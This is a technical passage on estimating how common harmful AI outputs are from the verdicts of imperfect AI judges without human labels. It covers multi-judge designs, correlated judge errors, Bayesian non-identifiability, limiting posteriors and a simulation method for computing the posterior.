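Estimates can still be very poor when there are as many equations as unknowns. Gustafson calculated the accuracy of Hui and Walter's design, which uses two tests and two groups, for 2,000 subjects, an average prevalence of 30% and moderately good tests. With prevalences of 25% and 35% in the two groups, the typical error in the estimated average prevalence was about 12 percentage points, roughly double the error when the groups differed by 20 percentage points. As the difference shrinks to zero, the error grows without limit, because the second group's equations become copies of the first's. Randomly splitting one group in two therefore doesn't improve the estimate.

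For AI judges, collecting enough outputs is often easier than finding groups whose harm prevalence differs enough. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outputs, so in Gustafson's example about 290,000 outputs would reduce it from 12 percentage points to one. But if two equally large groups have an average harm prevalence of 1.25%, their prevalences can differ by at most 2.5 percentage points.

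*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies Hui and Walter's method to machine-learning classifiers. If only one population is available, it proposes splitting the data in two with latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups. The two groups may well differ in prevalence, but they may also differ in error rates, as the groups split by transcript length did.

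### Three judges

Three independent judges need no second group. There are eight possible patterns of verdicts, hence seven equations, and seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues give a short proof that the equations have a solution. Write v for π(1 − π), and J₁, J₂ and J₃ for the judges' Youden indices. Independent judges vary together only because they respond to the same truth, so the covariance of judges 1 and 2 is

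c₁₂ = v·J₁·J₂,

and similarly for the other pairs. The third central moment, which is the average product of the three verdicts' deviations from their means, is

T = v(1 − 2π)·J₁·J₂·J₃.

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

T²/(c₁₂·c₁₃·c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)²/v = 1/v − 4.

Verdicts alone are enough to compute the left side, which gives v. If every J is positive, the sign of T shows whether π is below or above one half. For three independent judges with Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.96, and a prevalence of 1.25%, each covariance is 0.0079 and T is about 0.00616. The ratio is 77, so v is 1/81 and π is 1.25%.

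This is the best of the label-free designs on paper. Everything in it depends on the judges' errors being independent.

### Whether judges err independently

Suppose that none of the outputs are harmful, but 5% are violent fiction. Each of three judges independently flags 81% of the fiction and 1% of everything else, so each flags 5% of all outputs. The formula returns a prevalence of 5%, with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.99. That 5% is the share of outputs that are violent fiction, which the judges tend to mistake for harm, while the true prevalence of harm is zero.

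The verdicts do not reveal this. In a balanced design, as Gustafson notes, estimating the unknowns uses all the equations, so none are left to test the assumption. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. When the readers' errors were assumed to be independent, the second reader had the highest estimated error rates, but the results were also consistent with the first and third readers sharing their errors. Four judges leave six spare equations, which makes a test possible, but Walter and Irwig warn that it may have low power and that a bad fit can have other causes. In the fiction example, the test would detect no problem however many judges were used, because their verdicts are independent once we know which outputs are fiction.

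Chen, Rambachan and Tamer report data in which AI judges made the same errors more often than independent judges would. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 items as toxic or not, and experts had determined the true labels. Each judge wrongly flagged between 13% and 15% of non-toxic items. All three judges flagged 4.3% of non-toxic items, compared with about 0.3% if their errors had been independent. All three missed 14.2% of toxic items, compared with 4.5% under independence.

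Putting the eight pattern frequencies into the three-judge formula gives a prevalence of 51%, but the true figure was 65%. The formula also overestimates every judge's accuracy, with J at 0.83, 0.79 and 0.32 instead of 0.67, 0.51 and 0.21. The estimated error rates all lie between 0 and 1 and reproduce the verdicts exactly, so nobody could have noticed a problem without the expert labels. Walter and Irwig had predicted this direction of error, because when observers share mistakes, an analysis that assumes independence counts the extra agreement as accuracy.

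Those three models are old, but newer ones also share their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60. Using models from different companies did not help much. Frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, but also among models from the same developer.

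Chen, Rambachan and Tamer list reasons to expect AI judges to share errors, including shared training corpora, synthetic data and alignment procedures. A different type of judge may share these errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of a specialised decision model's confident errors.

Hossain and colleagues report the result most favorable to a panel, an average correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. But the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and they shared errors with each other. Ten verdicts from five such models, each prompted in two ways, carried about as much information as verdicts from 3.5 independent judges. Even when the average correlation is low, every judge may flag the same few kinds of harmless output, and when harm is rare, these can account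 for most of the flags.

An analyst can drop the independence assumption. Gustafson's Model C does this by adding two unknowns to Model B, the covariance between the two tests among the diseased and among the healthy. The model then has eight unknowns and six equations, so it is again two equations short. Ameur and colleagues instead assume only that the dependence stays below some limit, which gives a range of prevalences rather than a single value. But they point out that the limit cannot be estimated from the verdicts, so it has to come from human labels, separate experiments or a range fixed in advance.

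## How Bayesian updating works when a quantity is not identified

Someone who has seen only the verdicts can still use Bayes' rule to get a posterior for the prevalence of harm. Part of that posterior comes from the verdicts and part comes unchanged from the prior. A change of variables separates the two parts.

### Updating between worlds

We can add a fourth world to the three that share a 5% flag rate. In the fourth, 10% of outputs are harmful and the judge has Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.96, so it flags 12% of outputs. Suppose someone gives the four worlds the prior probabilities below and then sees 500 flags in 10,000 outputs.

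| World | π | q | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0% | 5% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Perfect judge | 5% | 5% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Missed harm | 10% | 5% | 30% | 50.0% |
| Higher flag rate | 10% | 12% | 40% | below 10⁻¹²⁵ |

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, given in *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025), the posterior odds between two worlds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data in one world divided by their probability in the other. The prior odds of the missed-harm world against the perfect-judge world are 3 to 2. Both worlds give any verdict counts the same probability, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 2 however many verdicts are collected.

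All three probabilities rose because the fourth world's 40% was split among them in proportion to their priors. The expected prevalence fell from 8% to 6.7%. The verdicts changed this person's belief about harm, but only by ruling out a flag rate of 12%. Further verdicts at a 5% flag rate will leave the estimate at 6.7%.

### The transparent parameterisation

Gustafson extends this reasoning to any number of worlds by rewriting the unknowns as a pair (φI, φN), where the distribution of the data depends only on φI. He calls this a *transparent parameterisation* because it makes the effect of non-identifiability easy to see.

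For single verdicts, φI is the flag rate q. For φN we can take any two quantities that determine π, Se and Sp once q is known. The prevalence and the specificity would do, and so would the two error rates. A convenient choice is

- w, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful (the judge's precision), and
- v, the share of cleared outputs that are harmful.

The prevalence is then

π = q·w + (1 − q)·v.

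In the table of 10,000 outputs from the first section, 105 of the 500 flagged outputs are harmful, so w = 0.21, and 20 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs are harmful, so v = 0.0021. Together they make up 1.05% + 0.20% = 1.25% of all outputs. Any values of w and v between 0 and 1 are compatible with any flag rate, and the judge is better than chance when w is larger than v. The likelihood contains neither w nor v.

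The posterior follows in three steps.

1. Write the prior as p(φI)·p(φN | φI), which is always possible.
2. Multiply by the likelihood, which contains only φI. This gives p(φI, φN | data) ∝ p(data | φI)·p(φI)·p(φN | φI).
3. Integrate over φN. The last factor integrates to one, so p(φI | data) ∝ p(data | φI)·p(φI), which is the ordinary posterior for the flag rate.

Putting the third line into the second gives

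p(φI, φN | data) = p(φI | data)·p(φN | φI).

For someone who already knew the flag rate, the verdicts would change nothing.

As the number of verdicts grows, the first factor narrows like the posterior for a coin. Its standard deviation is about √(q(1 − q)/n), and its probability concentrates at the true flag rate, q₀, as long as the prior did not exclude values near q₀. The second factor does not contain the data, so more verdicts do not change it. The *limiting posterior* is therefore a point mass at φI = q₀ combined with the conditional prior p(φN | φI = q₀). Gustafson (2011) states this result in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, and Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, credits the rigorous proof to Moon and Schorfheide (2012).

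As verdicts accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the combinations of π, Se and Sp that satisfy the flag-rate equation. The prior alone determines how the posterior stays spread across those combinations.

### Indirect learning

To find the belief about φN on its own, average the conditional prior over the posterior for the flag rate:

p(φN | data) = ∫ p(φN | φI)·p(φI | data) dφI.

If φN and φI are independent in the prior, the right-hand side is p(φN), so the verdicts don't change the belief about φN. If φN and φI are dependent, learning about the flag rate also changes the belief about φN. Gustafson calls this *indirect learning*.

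How much someone learns from the verdicts can depend on which quantity they ask about. In a published comment on Gustafson's 2005 paper, Wesley Johnson and Timothy Hanson work through a model that fits the judge well. Suppose precision, w, has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, whatever the flag rate, q. The share of all outputs that are both flagged and harmful is q·w. Before the verdicts, this share could have been almost 100%. Once the verdicts show that the flag rate is 5%, the share is uniform from 0 to 5%, but precision is still uniform from 0 to 1.

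The link between φI and φN can come from opinion, such as a belief that judges with high flag rates tend to be careless, or from arithmetic. The harmful outputs that a judge flags cannot outnumber all its flags, so π·Se ≤ q. If the prior rules out sensitivities below 0.80, a 5% flag rate means prevalence is at most 0.05/0.80 = 6.25%. Gustafson notes that in problems of this type the possible values of φN often depend on φI, and he regards the resulting learning as intrinsic to the problem, although it looks subjective. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the 0.80 bound is still an assumption that no set of verdict counts could contradict.

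Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes the limit on such learning as "no Bayesian free lunch", meaning that there are always quantities whose posterior is identical to their prior. In Johnson and Hanson's model, precision is one such quantity.

Even when the prior links prevalence π to the flag rate q, we can construct a quantity that we cannot learn about from verdicts. Let u be the percentile of the true prevalence in the prior for π conditional on q. If that conditional prior is continuous at every flag rate, u is always uniform from 0 to 1, so it is independent of q and verdicts cannot change our belief about it. For example, a person might conclude from a 5% flag rate that the prevalence is probably between 1% and 6%, but they cannot learn from verdicts whether it is above or below the median of their distribution.

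### Why the posterior mean settles down

The posterior mean of π behaves much better than this might suggest. Let m(q) = E[π | q] be the prevalence that the prior leads someone to expect at flag rate q. Given q, the verdicts carry no further information about π, so

E[π | data] = E[ E[π | q, data] | data ] = E[m(q) | data].

The right-hand side is the posterior mean of a function of q. Because q is identified, standard large-sample theory applies when m is smooth. Over repeated samples of n outputs, the posterior mean is approximately normal, with mean m(q₀) and standard deviation |m′(q₀)|·√(q₀(1 − q₀)/n), where m′ is the slope of m.

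For example, let w be uniform from 0 to 1 and v uniform from 0 to 2%, both independent of each other and of q. Then

m(q) = 0.5q + 0.01(1 − q),

which is 3.45% at q = 5%, with a slope of 0.49. With 10,000 verdicts, the posterior mean varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points, and with a million verdicts about 0.011. A team that repeated its analysis on fresh traffic would get nearly the same estimate every time, and might take that for precision. But the posterior for π has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points in both cases.

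The posterior mean converges to m(q₀), which need not be close to the true prevalence. If the true prevalence is the 1.25% in the first section's table, the estimate ends up 2.2 percentage points too high. Gustafson adds the squared bias to the sampling variance and takes the square root, which gives a typical error of 2.203 percentage points with 10,000 verdicts and 2.200 with a million.

He also tested this theory by simulating two medical tests given to 2,000 people from a single population. For the four combinations of two sets of true values and two priors, the formula predicted typical errors in the estimated prevalence of 1.5, 3.7, 7.9 and 5.0 percentage points. In 200 simulated datasets for each set of true values, the errors were 1.9, 3.7, 7.6 and 5.4 points.

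### Whether this is a difficulty for Bayesians

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, attribute to Dennis Lindley (1971) the remark that non-identification causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach. If the prior is *proper*, meaning that its total probability is one, Bayes' rule gives a well-defined posterior whether or not the model is identified, and that posterior still describes what a person with that prior should believe. Alan Gelfand and Sujit Sahu nearly agree in their comment on Gustafson. They write that with proper priors there is no identifiability problem, "perhaps only that there may be no Bayesian learning for some parameters", which is exactly the problem for someone who wants to learn how common harm is.

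Part of the dispute is about what "identified" should mean:

- **Kadane (1974)** treated identification as a property of the likelihood, which is the same for Bayesians and everyone else. On this view a prior cannot make a parameter identified.
- **Dawid (1979)** gave a definition in Bayesian terms, which Sosa and colleagues set out. A parameter φN is nonidentifiable if p(φN | φI, data) = p(φN | φI). This holds exactly when the likelihood does not depend on φN, so in practice Dawid and Kadane agree.
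- **Poirier (1998)** stressed that data can be uninformative about φN once φI is known and still change the overall belief about φN. Indirect learning is possible for that reason.

By all of these standards, verdicts do not identify π.

Some Bayesians have used "identified" more loosely. In Gelman and Goodrich (2014), *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, Andrew Gelman starts from the idea that a model is identified if its posterior is proper. By that definition, π would be identified even before the judge had read anything. Gelman raises a similar worry about cases where the data leave a parameter's proper prior unchanged, and suggests measuring identification by how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In the comments, Radford Neal defended the usual definition and argued that the prior is irrelevant to it. Gelman eventually agreed to stop using the term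 in Bayesian work.

A measure of how far beliefs have moved would be misleading if applied to the judge's verdicts, because it would count indirect learning in full. Someone who assumes the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.80 starts out thinking any prevalence is possible and, after seeing the verdicts, concludes that it is at most 6.25%. The measure would be large, even though the verdicts don't support the assumption that sensitivity is at least 0.80.

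Florens and Simoni find that in ordinary parametric models a prior can identify an otherwise unidentified parameter only if the prior is degenerate, meaning it leaves no uncertainty about what the data cannot determine. They call this identification completely artificial. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with guessed error rates amounts to using such a prior, since it puts all the probability on one value of Se and one of Sp.

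Lindley's point is correct in that the calculation works and the posterior keeps its meaning. *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (Neath and Samaniego, 1997) examines whether the answer is useful. Gustafson (2009), in *What Are the Limits of Posterior Distributions Arising From Nonidentified Models*, also sees no conceptual difficulty in using proper priors, but recommends working out the limiting posterior to see how informative the data could ever be.

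### Improper priors

Lindley's argument requires a proper prior. An *improper* prior is a density whose integral is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. People often use one to express ignorance, and in identified problems it usually causes no problems because the data soon produce a proper posterior.

Uniform priors on π, Se and Sp are proper, since all three lie between 0 and 1. A problem arises when someone works with log odds, ln[w/(1 − w)], as logistic regression does, and chooses a prior that is flat on that unbounded scale. On the original scale, this prior is proportional to 1/[w(1 − w)], whose integral from 0 to 1 is infinite. The same prior would be harmless for the flag rate q, because 500 flags and 9,500 clearances would give a proper posterior centred on 5%. But the verdicts don't change the prior for precision, so its "posterior" still has an infinite integral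 and no mean or credible interval.

Sosa and colleagues give the general rule that when the likelihood depends only on φI, the joint posterior is proper if and only if the posterior for φI and the conditional prior for φN are both proper. The physics-style example in *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) illustrates this. A flat prior on the unidentified parameter blocks the calculation at its first step, but a proper prior would let it continue.

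Analysts can miss the problem because they usually compute posteriors by simulation, and the simulated flag rates may look normal. Gustafson warns that these methods make it easy to skip checking whether a posterior exists. Johnson and Hanson report "horrendous difficulties" in getting simulations to converge when they put flat priors on a logistic regression whose outcome came from an imperfect test. A mildly informative prior resolved these difficulties.

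*Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) dissents, defending an improper posterior as a legitimate state of knowledge that may mean only that someone should collect more data. Here, the data would have to be labels. If an expert examined two flagged outputs and found one harmful and one harmless, the improper prior above would become uniform, whereas another million verdicts would leave that prior unchanged.

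### Agreement about verdicts, disagreement about harm

People often defend subjective priors by saying that enough data will overwhelm them, as happened with the coin in the first section. Two standard theorems support this. Doob's consistency theorem implies that the posterior concentrates on the true parameter value, except possibly when that value lies in a set with prior probability zero. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior comes to resemble a narrow normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable.

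Both theorems apply to q, but neither applies to π. Doob's theorem requires that an infinite sequence of data would reveal the parameter, and an infinite sequence of verdicts would reveal only q. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem requires a single maximum likelihood estimate. Jiang points out that partially identified models, such as the one for the judge's verdicts, do not have one.

A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins (1962) still holds when a quantity is not identified, because it concerns forecasts of future data. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves it. Suppose two analysts see the same data, and neither gives probability zero to any set of data sequences to which the other gives positive probability. Then each can be certain that their probabilities for all future observations will converge. The condition fails, and their forecasts never converge, if one analyst is certain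 that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it does so 75% of the time.

In QuantEcon's main example, a sceptic starts as if they had already seen seven tails, and an optimist as if they had seen seven heads. They initially expect heads with probabilities 1/9 and 8/9, respectively. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the distance between their forecasts, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. For a coin with a fixed bias, the lecture attributes this convergence to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem rather than to Blackwell and Dubins' guarantee, which covers only sequences drawn from the analysts' own priors.

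If the sceptic and the optimist hold those priors about the judge's flag rate, then after 500 flags in 10,000 outputs, the sceptic puts the probability that the judge will flag the next output at 5.01% and the optimist puts it at 5.08%. After a million verdicts at the same rate, both put it at 5.00%.

Suppose they also hold the same pair of priors about precision, independent of the flag rate, and both think v is uniform from 0 to 2%. The sceptic expects one flag in nine to be right and the optimist expects eight in nine, and no verdict changes either figure. Their estimates of the prevalence settle at about 1.5% and 5.4%. They will agree on how many flags to expect next month and how many reviewers they need to read them. They could not settle their disagreement by betting on future verdicts, because they would quote the same odds. They would have to bet on what an expert finds in a sample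 of the flags.

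## The posterior for prevalence after unlimited verdicts

The sceptic and the optimist had opinions about precision, but people more often have opinions about how common harm is and how good the judge is. For one simple prior of that kind, the posterior after unlimited verdicts has an exact formula, which goes back to Gustafson (2010), *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models*. With that prior and a 5% flag rate, the posterior for prevalence runs from 0 to 8.3%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and more verdicts do not narrow it.

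### A uniform prior above two bounds

The prior treats the three unknowns as independent:

- π is uniform from 0 to 1.
- Se is uniform from a to 1.
- Sp is uniform from b to 1.

The bounds a and b must add up to more than 1, which guarantees that the judge is better than chance. For the judge that flags 5% of outputs, we can use a = 0.6 and b = 0.9. Someone with this prior is certain that the judge catches at least 60% of harmful outputs and clears at least 90% of harmless ones, but has no other opinion about its accuracy. The flat prior on prevalence has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Few people expect half of real traffic to be harmful, but the flat prior keeps the algebra short.

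*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also confines a judge's error rates to intervals, but it computes the intervals from human-labelled outputs. Without labels, the bounds are assumptions, and real judges can break them. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that take audio input, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of 186 unsafe responses and cleared 271 of 314 safe ones, so its sensitivity was about 98% but its specificity was only 86%. All 43 false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. The judges that missed more than half of the cases on long web-browsing transcripts would break the bound on sensitivity instead.

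### Deriving the density

Inside the bounds, the prior density of (π, Se, Sp) is constant. Four steps turn it into the limiting posterior for π.

**1. Replace π with q.** For fixed error rates, the flag rate is a straight line in π with slope J = Se + Sp − 1. A narrow range of flag rates of width dq therefore corresponds to a range of prevalences of width dq/J. This factor is the *Jacobian* of the change of variables, and it gives

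p(q, Se, Sp) ∝ 1/(Se + Sp − 1), for 1 − Sp < q < Se, Se > a and Sp > b.

The condition 1 − Sp < q < Se is the old condition that π lies between 0 and 1.

**2.** Unlimited verdicts reveal only q, so the limiting posterior is the prior conditional on the true value of q. As a function of Se and Sp, this density is still proportional to 1/(Se + Sp − 1).

**3. Replace Se with π.** Write f for the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp. With q fixed, the flag-rate equation gives

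Se = f + (q − f)/π.

Differentiating with respect to π, at fixed f, gives a second Jacobian of (q − f)/π². The same equation gives J = Se − f = (q − f)/π, so the factor 1/J from the first step equals π/(q − f). The product of the two factors is

[π/(q − f)] · [(q − f)/π²] = 1/π.

**4. Integrate out f.** The joint density of π and f is now proportional to 1/π, which does not contain f. Integrating over f therefore only requires the length of the interval of false-positive rates that the prior allows at each π. Four limits determine that interval:

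- f can't be negative.
- f can't exceed 1 − b.
- Se can't exceed 1, which means f ≥ (q − π)/(1 − π).
- Se can't fall below a, which means f ≤ (q − aπ)/(1 − π).

The limiting posterior density is the length of the interval divided by π:

p(π | q) ∝ (1/π) · [ min{(q − aπ)/(1 − π), 1 − b} − max{(q − π)/(1 − π), 0} ].

The "min" is the highest false-positive rate that fits the flag rate at that prevalence, and the "max" is the lowest. The density is zero wherever the "min" is less than the "max", because no judge fits the flag rate there.

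### Where the density is above zero

Gustafson writes the range of possible prevalences, called the *support*, as

1 − (1 − q)/b\* < π < q/a\*, where a\* = max{a, q} and b\* = max{b, 1 − q}.

The upper end comes from a judge with no false positives and the lowest sensitivity the prior allows. The lower end comes from a judge that catches all the harm and has the highest allowed false-positive rate. If q is at most 1 − b, false positives alone could account for every flag, so the lower end is zero. The starred bounds deal with such cases, since a better-than-chance judge with a 5% flag rate can't have a specificity below 0.95, whatever b is.

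Gustafson plots the density for a = 0.7 and b = 0.85 at several flag rates. At q = 10%, the support runs from 0 to 14.3%. At q = 40%, false positives can no longer explain all the flags, and the support runs from 29.4% to 57.1%. Chen and colleagues get the same endpoints from a and b without using any probability distribution.

### The judge that flags 5%

For q = 5%, a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, the calculation at a few prevalences looks like this:

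| π | Flags due to harm, as a share of all outputs | Allowed false-positive rates | Length of that interval | Length divided by π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% to 1% | 4.04% to 4.44% | 0.40 points | 0.404 |
| 4% | 2.4% to 4% | 1.04% to 2.71% | 1.67 points | 0.417 |
| 7% | 4.2% to 5% | 0% to 0.86% | 0.86 points | 0.123 |
| 9% | at least 5.4% | none | – | 0 |

At a prevalence of 1%, harmful outputs can account for between 0.6 and 1 percentage point of the 5% flag rate, so false positives must supply the rest. At 4%, they can account for between 2.4 and 4 points. The range of allowed false-positive rates is about four times as wide as at 1%, but dividing by π cancels almost all of the difference. At 7%, harmful outputs could account for all the flags, and only a very low false-positive rate fits. At 9%, even a judge that caught just 60% of harmful outputs would flag more than 5% of all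 outputs.

The density therefore has two pieces:

- 0.4/(1 − π) for π up to 5%,
- (0.05/π − 0.6)/(1 − π) for π from 5% to 8.3%.

Beyond 8.3%, it is zero. To turn it into a probability density, divide by its total area, which is

−0.4·ln(0.95) + 0.05·ln(5/3) − 0.55·ln(0.95 × 12/11) ≈ 0.0205 + 0.0059 = 0.0264.

The first piece holds 0.0205/0.0264, or about 78%, of the probability. The density there is nearly flat, so someone with this prior considers a prevalence of 0.5% almost exactly as plausible as one of 4.5%. The density then falls steadily to zero. The mean is 3.3%, the median 3.2% and the standard deviation 1.97 percentage points. The central 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7.1%.

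The bound b = 0.9 has no effect on these numbers. A 5% flag rate rules out false-positive rates above 5%, so b = 0.8 or b = 0.95 would give the same limiting posterior. SARSteer's judge has a specificity of 86%, which is below the bound, but at that specificity it would flag at least 14% of the traffic and so could not produce a 5% flag rate. (Its specificity on ordinary traffic could be much higher, if refusals of that kind are rare there.) The bound a = 0.6 does matter, because it sets the upper limit of 8.3%.

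For flag rates up to 10%, the density scales with the flag rate but barely changes shape. Its mean stays at about two-thirds of the flag rate and its standard deviation at about 39% of it. If the judge flags 1% of outputs, this person's posterior has a mean of about 0.65% and a standard deviation of about 0.39 percentage points. A lower flag rate therefore reduces the uncertainty in percentage points, but not as a proportion of the estimate.

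### Why plugging in average error rates fails

A quicker method would be to put the prior's average error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula. The averages are Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95, and the formula gives

(0.05 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.

The quick estimate is that none of the traffic is harmful, while the posterior mean is 3.3%. The quick estimate is too low because it keeps the prior average specificity of 0.95 even after the flag rate is known. A 5% flag rate rules out every specificity below 0.95, where half of the prior lies.

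Adding error bars does not fix this. The *delta method*, a standard way to compute them, replaces a formula with a straight line near the best guess and treats the result as normally distributed. Here it would give a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, with half of its probability on negative prevalences. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) describes a related failure with the Santa Clara antibody survey. The test's false-positive rate in calibration was 0.5% and the survey's positive rate was 1.5%, close enough that the posterior for prevalence had a second peak at zero. An approximation built around one best guess can miss such a peak.

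### What happens to beliefs about the judge

The verdicts also change what this person believes about the judge. Integrating the density from step 2 over Se leaves

p(f | q) ∝ ln[(1 − f)/(0.6 − f)], for f between 0 and 5%.

The false-positive rate started out uniform from 0 to 10% and ends up almost uniform from 0 to 5%, with a density that rises by only about 7% across that range. The verdicts narrow the rate indirectly, through arithmetic.

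The change in sensitivity is smaller and less obvious. The mean sensitivity falls from 0.80 to about 0.78, although every value from 0.6 to 1 remains possible. This fall comes from the factor 1/J. Two judges with a specificity of 0.96 and sensitivities of 0.60 and 1 have J values of 0.56 and 0.96. The flag rate lies between 4.95% and 5.05% over a range of prevalences 0.18 percentage points wide for the weaker judge, but only 0.10 points wide for the stronger one. Under a flat prior on prevalence, a flag rate near 5% is therefore 1.7 times as probable with the weaker judge, so observing one shifts belief towards weaker judges.

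Pirikahu, Jones and Hazelton (2021), in *Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models*, describe the combinations that fit the data best as a ridge in the space of unknowns. With limited data, the ridge has some thickness, and it is thicker where J is small. The factor 1/J accounts for this difference in thickness. Spreading the flat prior evenly over the allowed pairs of Se and Sp leaves out this factor and gives slightly wrong answers.

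### Why the spread stops shrinking

The law of total variance splits the posterior variance of π into two parts:

Var(π | data) = E[Var(π | q) | data] + Var(E[π | q] | data).

The first part is the variance that would remain if the flag rate were known exactly, averaged over the flag rates that are still plausible. The second part comes from uncertainty about the flag rate, and it shrinks to zero roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of verdicts n grows. The first part converges to Var(π | q₀), where q₀ is the true flag rate. When q₀ is 5%, this limit is (1.97 points)² ≈ 3.9 squared points.

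For samples in which the judge flags exactly 5%, the two parts are as follows. Standard deviations are in percentage points and variances in squared percentage points.

| Verdicts | Standard deviation of q | Variance left if q were known | Variance from not knowing q | Standard deviation of π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 4.2 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
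| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 2.0 |

Most of the reduction in uncertainty comes from the first hundred verdicts, which cut the standard deviation of the prevalence from 29 percentage points to 3.3. A third of the variance then comes from uncertainty about the flag rate. The rest of the variance is also larger than it will be after more verdicts, because flag rates well above 5% are still plausible and a higher flag rate is compatible with a wider range of prevalences.

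After the first 1,000 verdicts, another 999,000 would reduce the standard deviation of the prevalence only from 2.11 to 1.97 percentage points. If we knew that the judge's sensitivity was 0.84 and its specificity was 0.96, the same million verdicts would give a standard deviation of 0.03 points, about 70 times smaller.

This affects how many verdicts are worth paying for. Gustafson (2006), in *Sample size implications when biases are modelled rather than ignored*, compares two investigators planning the same study. One uses a model that allows for biased measurements and is not fully identified, while the other ignores the possible bias. When both weigh the value of more data against other studies they could run, the investigator who models the bias always chooses the smaller sample, sometimes by a wide margin. Similarly, a developer who takes the judge's verdicts to be correct would see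 a real benefit in going from 1,000 verdicts to a million, since the standard deviation of the flag rate falls by a factor of about 30, but one who admits not knowing the error rates would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

A similar limit applies to a different unknown, the judge's bias, when AI judges rank models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) includes this bias as a term c alongside the quality of the competing models. When the researchers moved c by 0.5 and refitted the quality scores, the fit worsened by 0.000 nats (units of natural log-likelihood) on all 24 pools of comparisons. The likelihood was flat in c, so the prior alone set the estimate, and the researchers conclude that more comparisons of the same type cannot replace a better design. Their paired design did make c estimable, though the estimate still depended partly on the priors.

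### Computing the posterior for any number of verdicts

The closed form applies to an unlimited number of verdicts. For a finite number, the appendix to Gustafson's 2011 report gives a calculation that needs only random numbers and the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which any statistics package provides. Suppose the judge has flagged k of n outputs.

1. Choose a and b with a + b > 1, and a number of draws M. Gustafson uses 20,000.
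2. For each i from 1 to M, draw Seᵢ uniformly from (a, 1) and Spᵢ uniformly from (b, 1). Set Jᵢ = Seᵢ + Spᵢ − 1.
3. Let G be the cumulative distribution function of the Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. For each draw, compute Dᵢ = [G(Seᵢ) − G(1 − Spᵢ)]/Jᵢ.
4. Pick a prevalence t. For each draw, compute the flag rate it implies, qᵢ = (1 − t)(1 − Spᵢ) + t·Seᵢ, and then Nᵢ = [G(qᵢ) − G(1 − Spᵢ)]/Jᵢ.
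5. Add up the Nᵢ and divide by the sum of the Dᵢ. The result, F(t), estimates the posterior probability that π is below t.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the same draws for a fine grid of values of t between 0 and 1.

The central 95% interval runs from the t at which F reaches 0.025 to the t at which it reaches 0.975. The posterior mean is the integral of 1 − F(t) from 0 to 1. The mean of π² is the integral of 2t·[1 − F(t)] over the same range, and the variance is that value minus the square of the posterior mean.

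The method works because, for fixed error rates, the flag rate rises with the prevalence, so the prevalence is below t exactly when the flag rate is below qᵢ. The beta distribution describes what we learn about the flag rate from the verdicts, and 1/Jᵢ is the Jacobian from the derivation. Subtracting G(1 − Spᵢ) removes the probability of flag rates below 1 − Spᵢ, which are impossible for a judge with specificity Spᵢ.

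Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 outputs and one draw has Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.96. For t = 1.25%, the implied flag rate is 5%. G(0.05) is about 0.49, G(0.04) is practically 0 and G(0.84) practically 1, so this draw adds 0.49/0.80 ≈ 0.61 to the sum of the Nᵢ and 1/0.80 = 1.25 to the sum of the Dᵢ. A draw with Sp = 0.92 would add almost nothing to either sum, because that judge would flag at least 8% of outputs.

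The random draws introduce some error of their own. A standard approximation for the error in F(t) is

√[Σ(Nᵢ − F(t)·Dᵢ)²] / ΣDᵢ.

With 20,000 draws and many verdicts, this is about half a percentage point of probability near the median. Increasing M reduces it but does not narrow the posterior.

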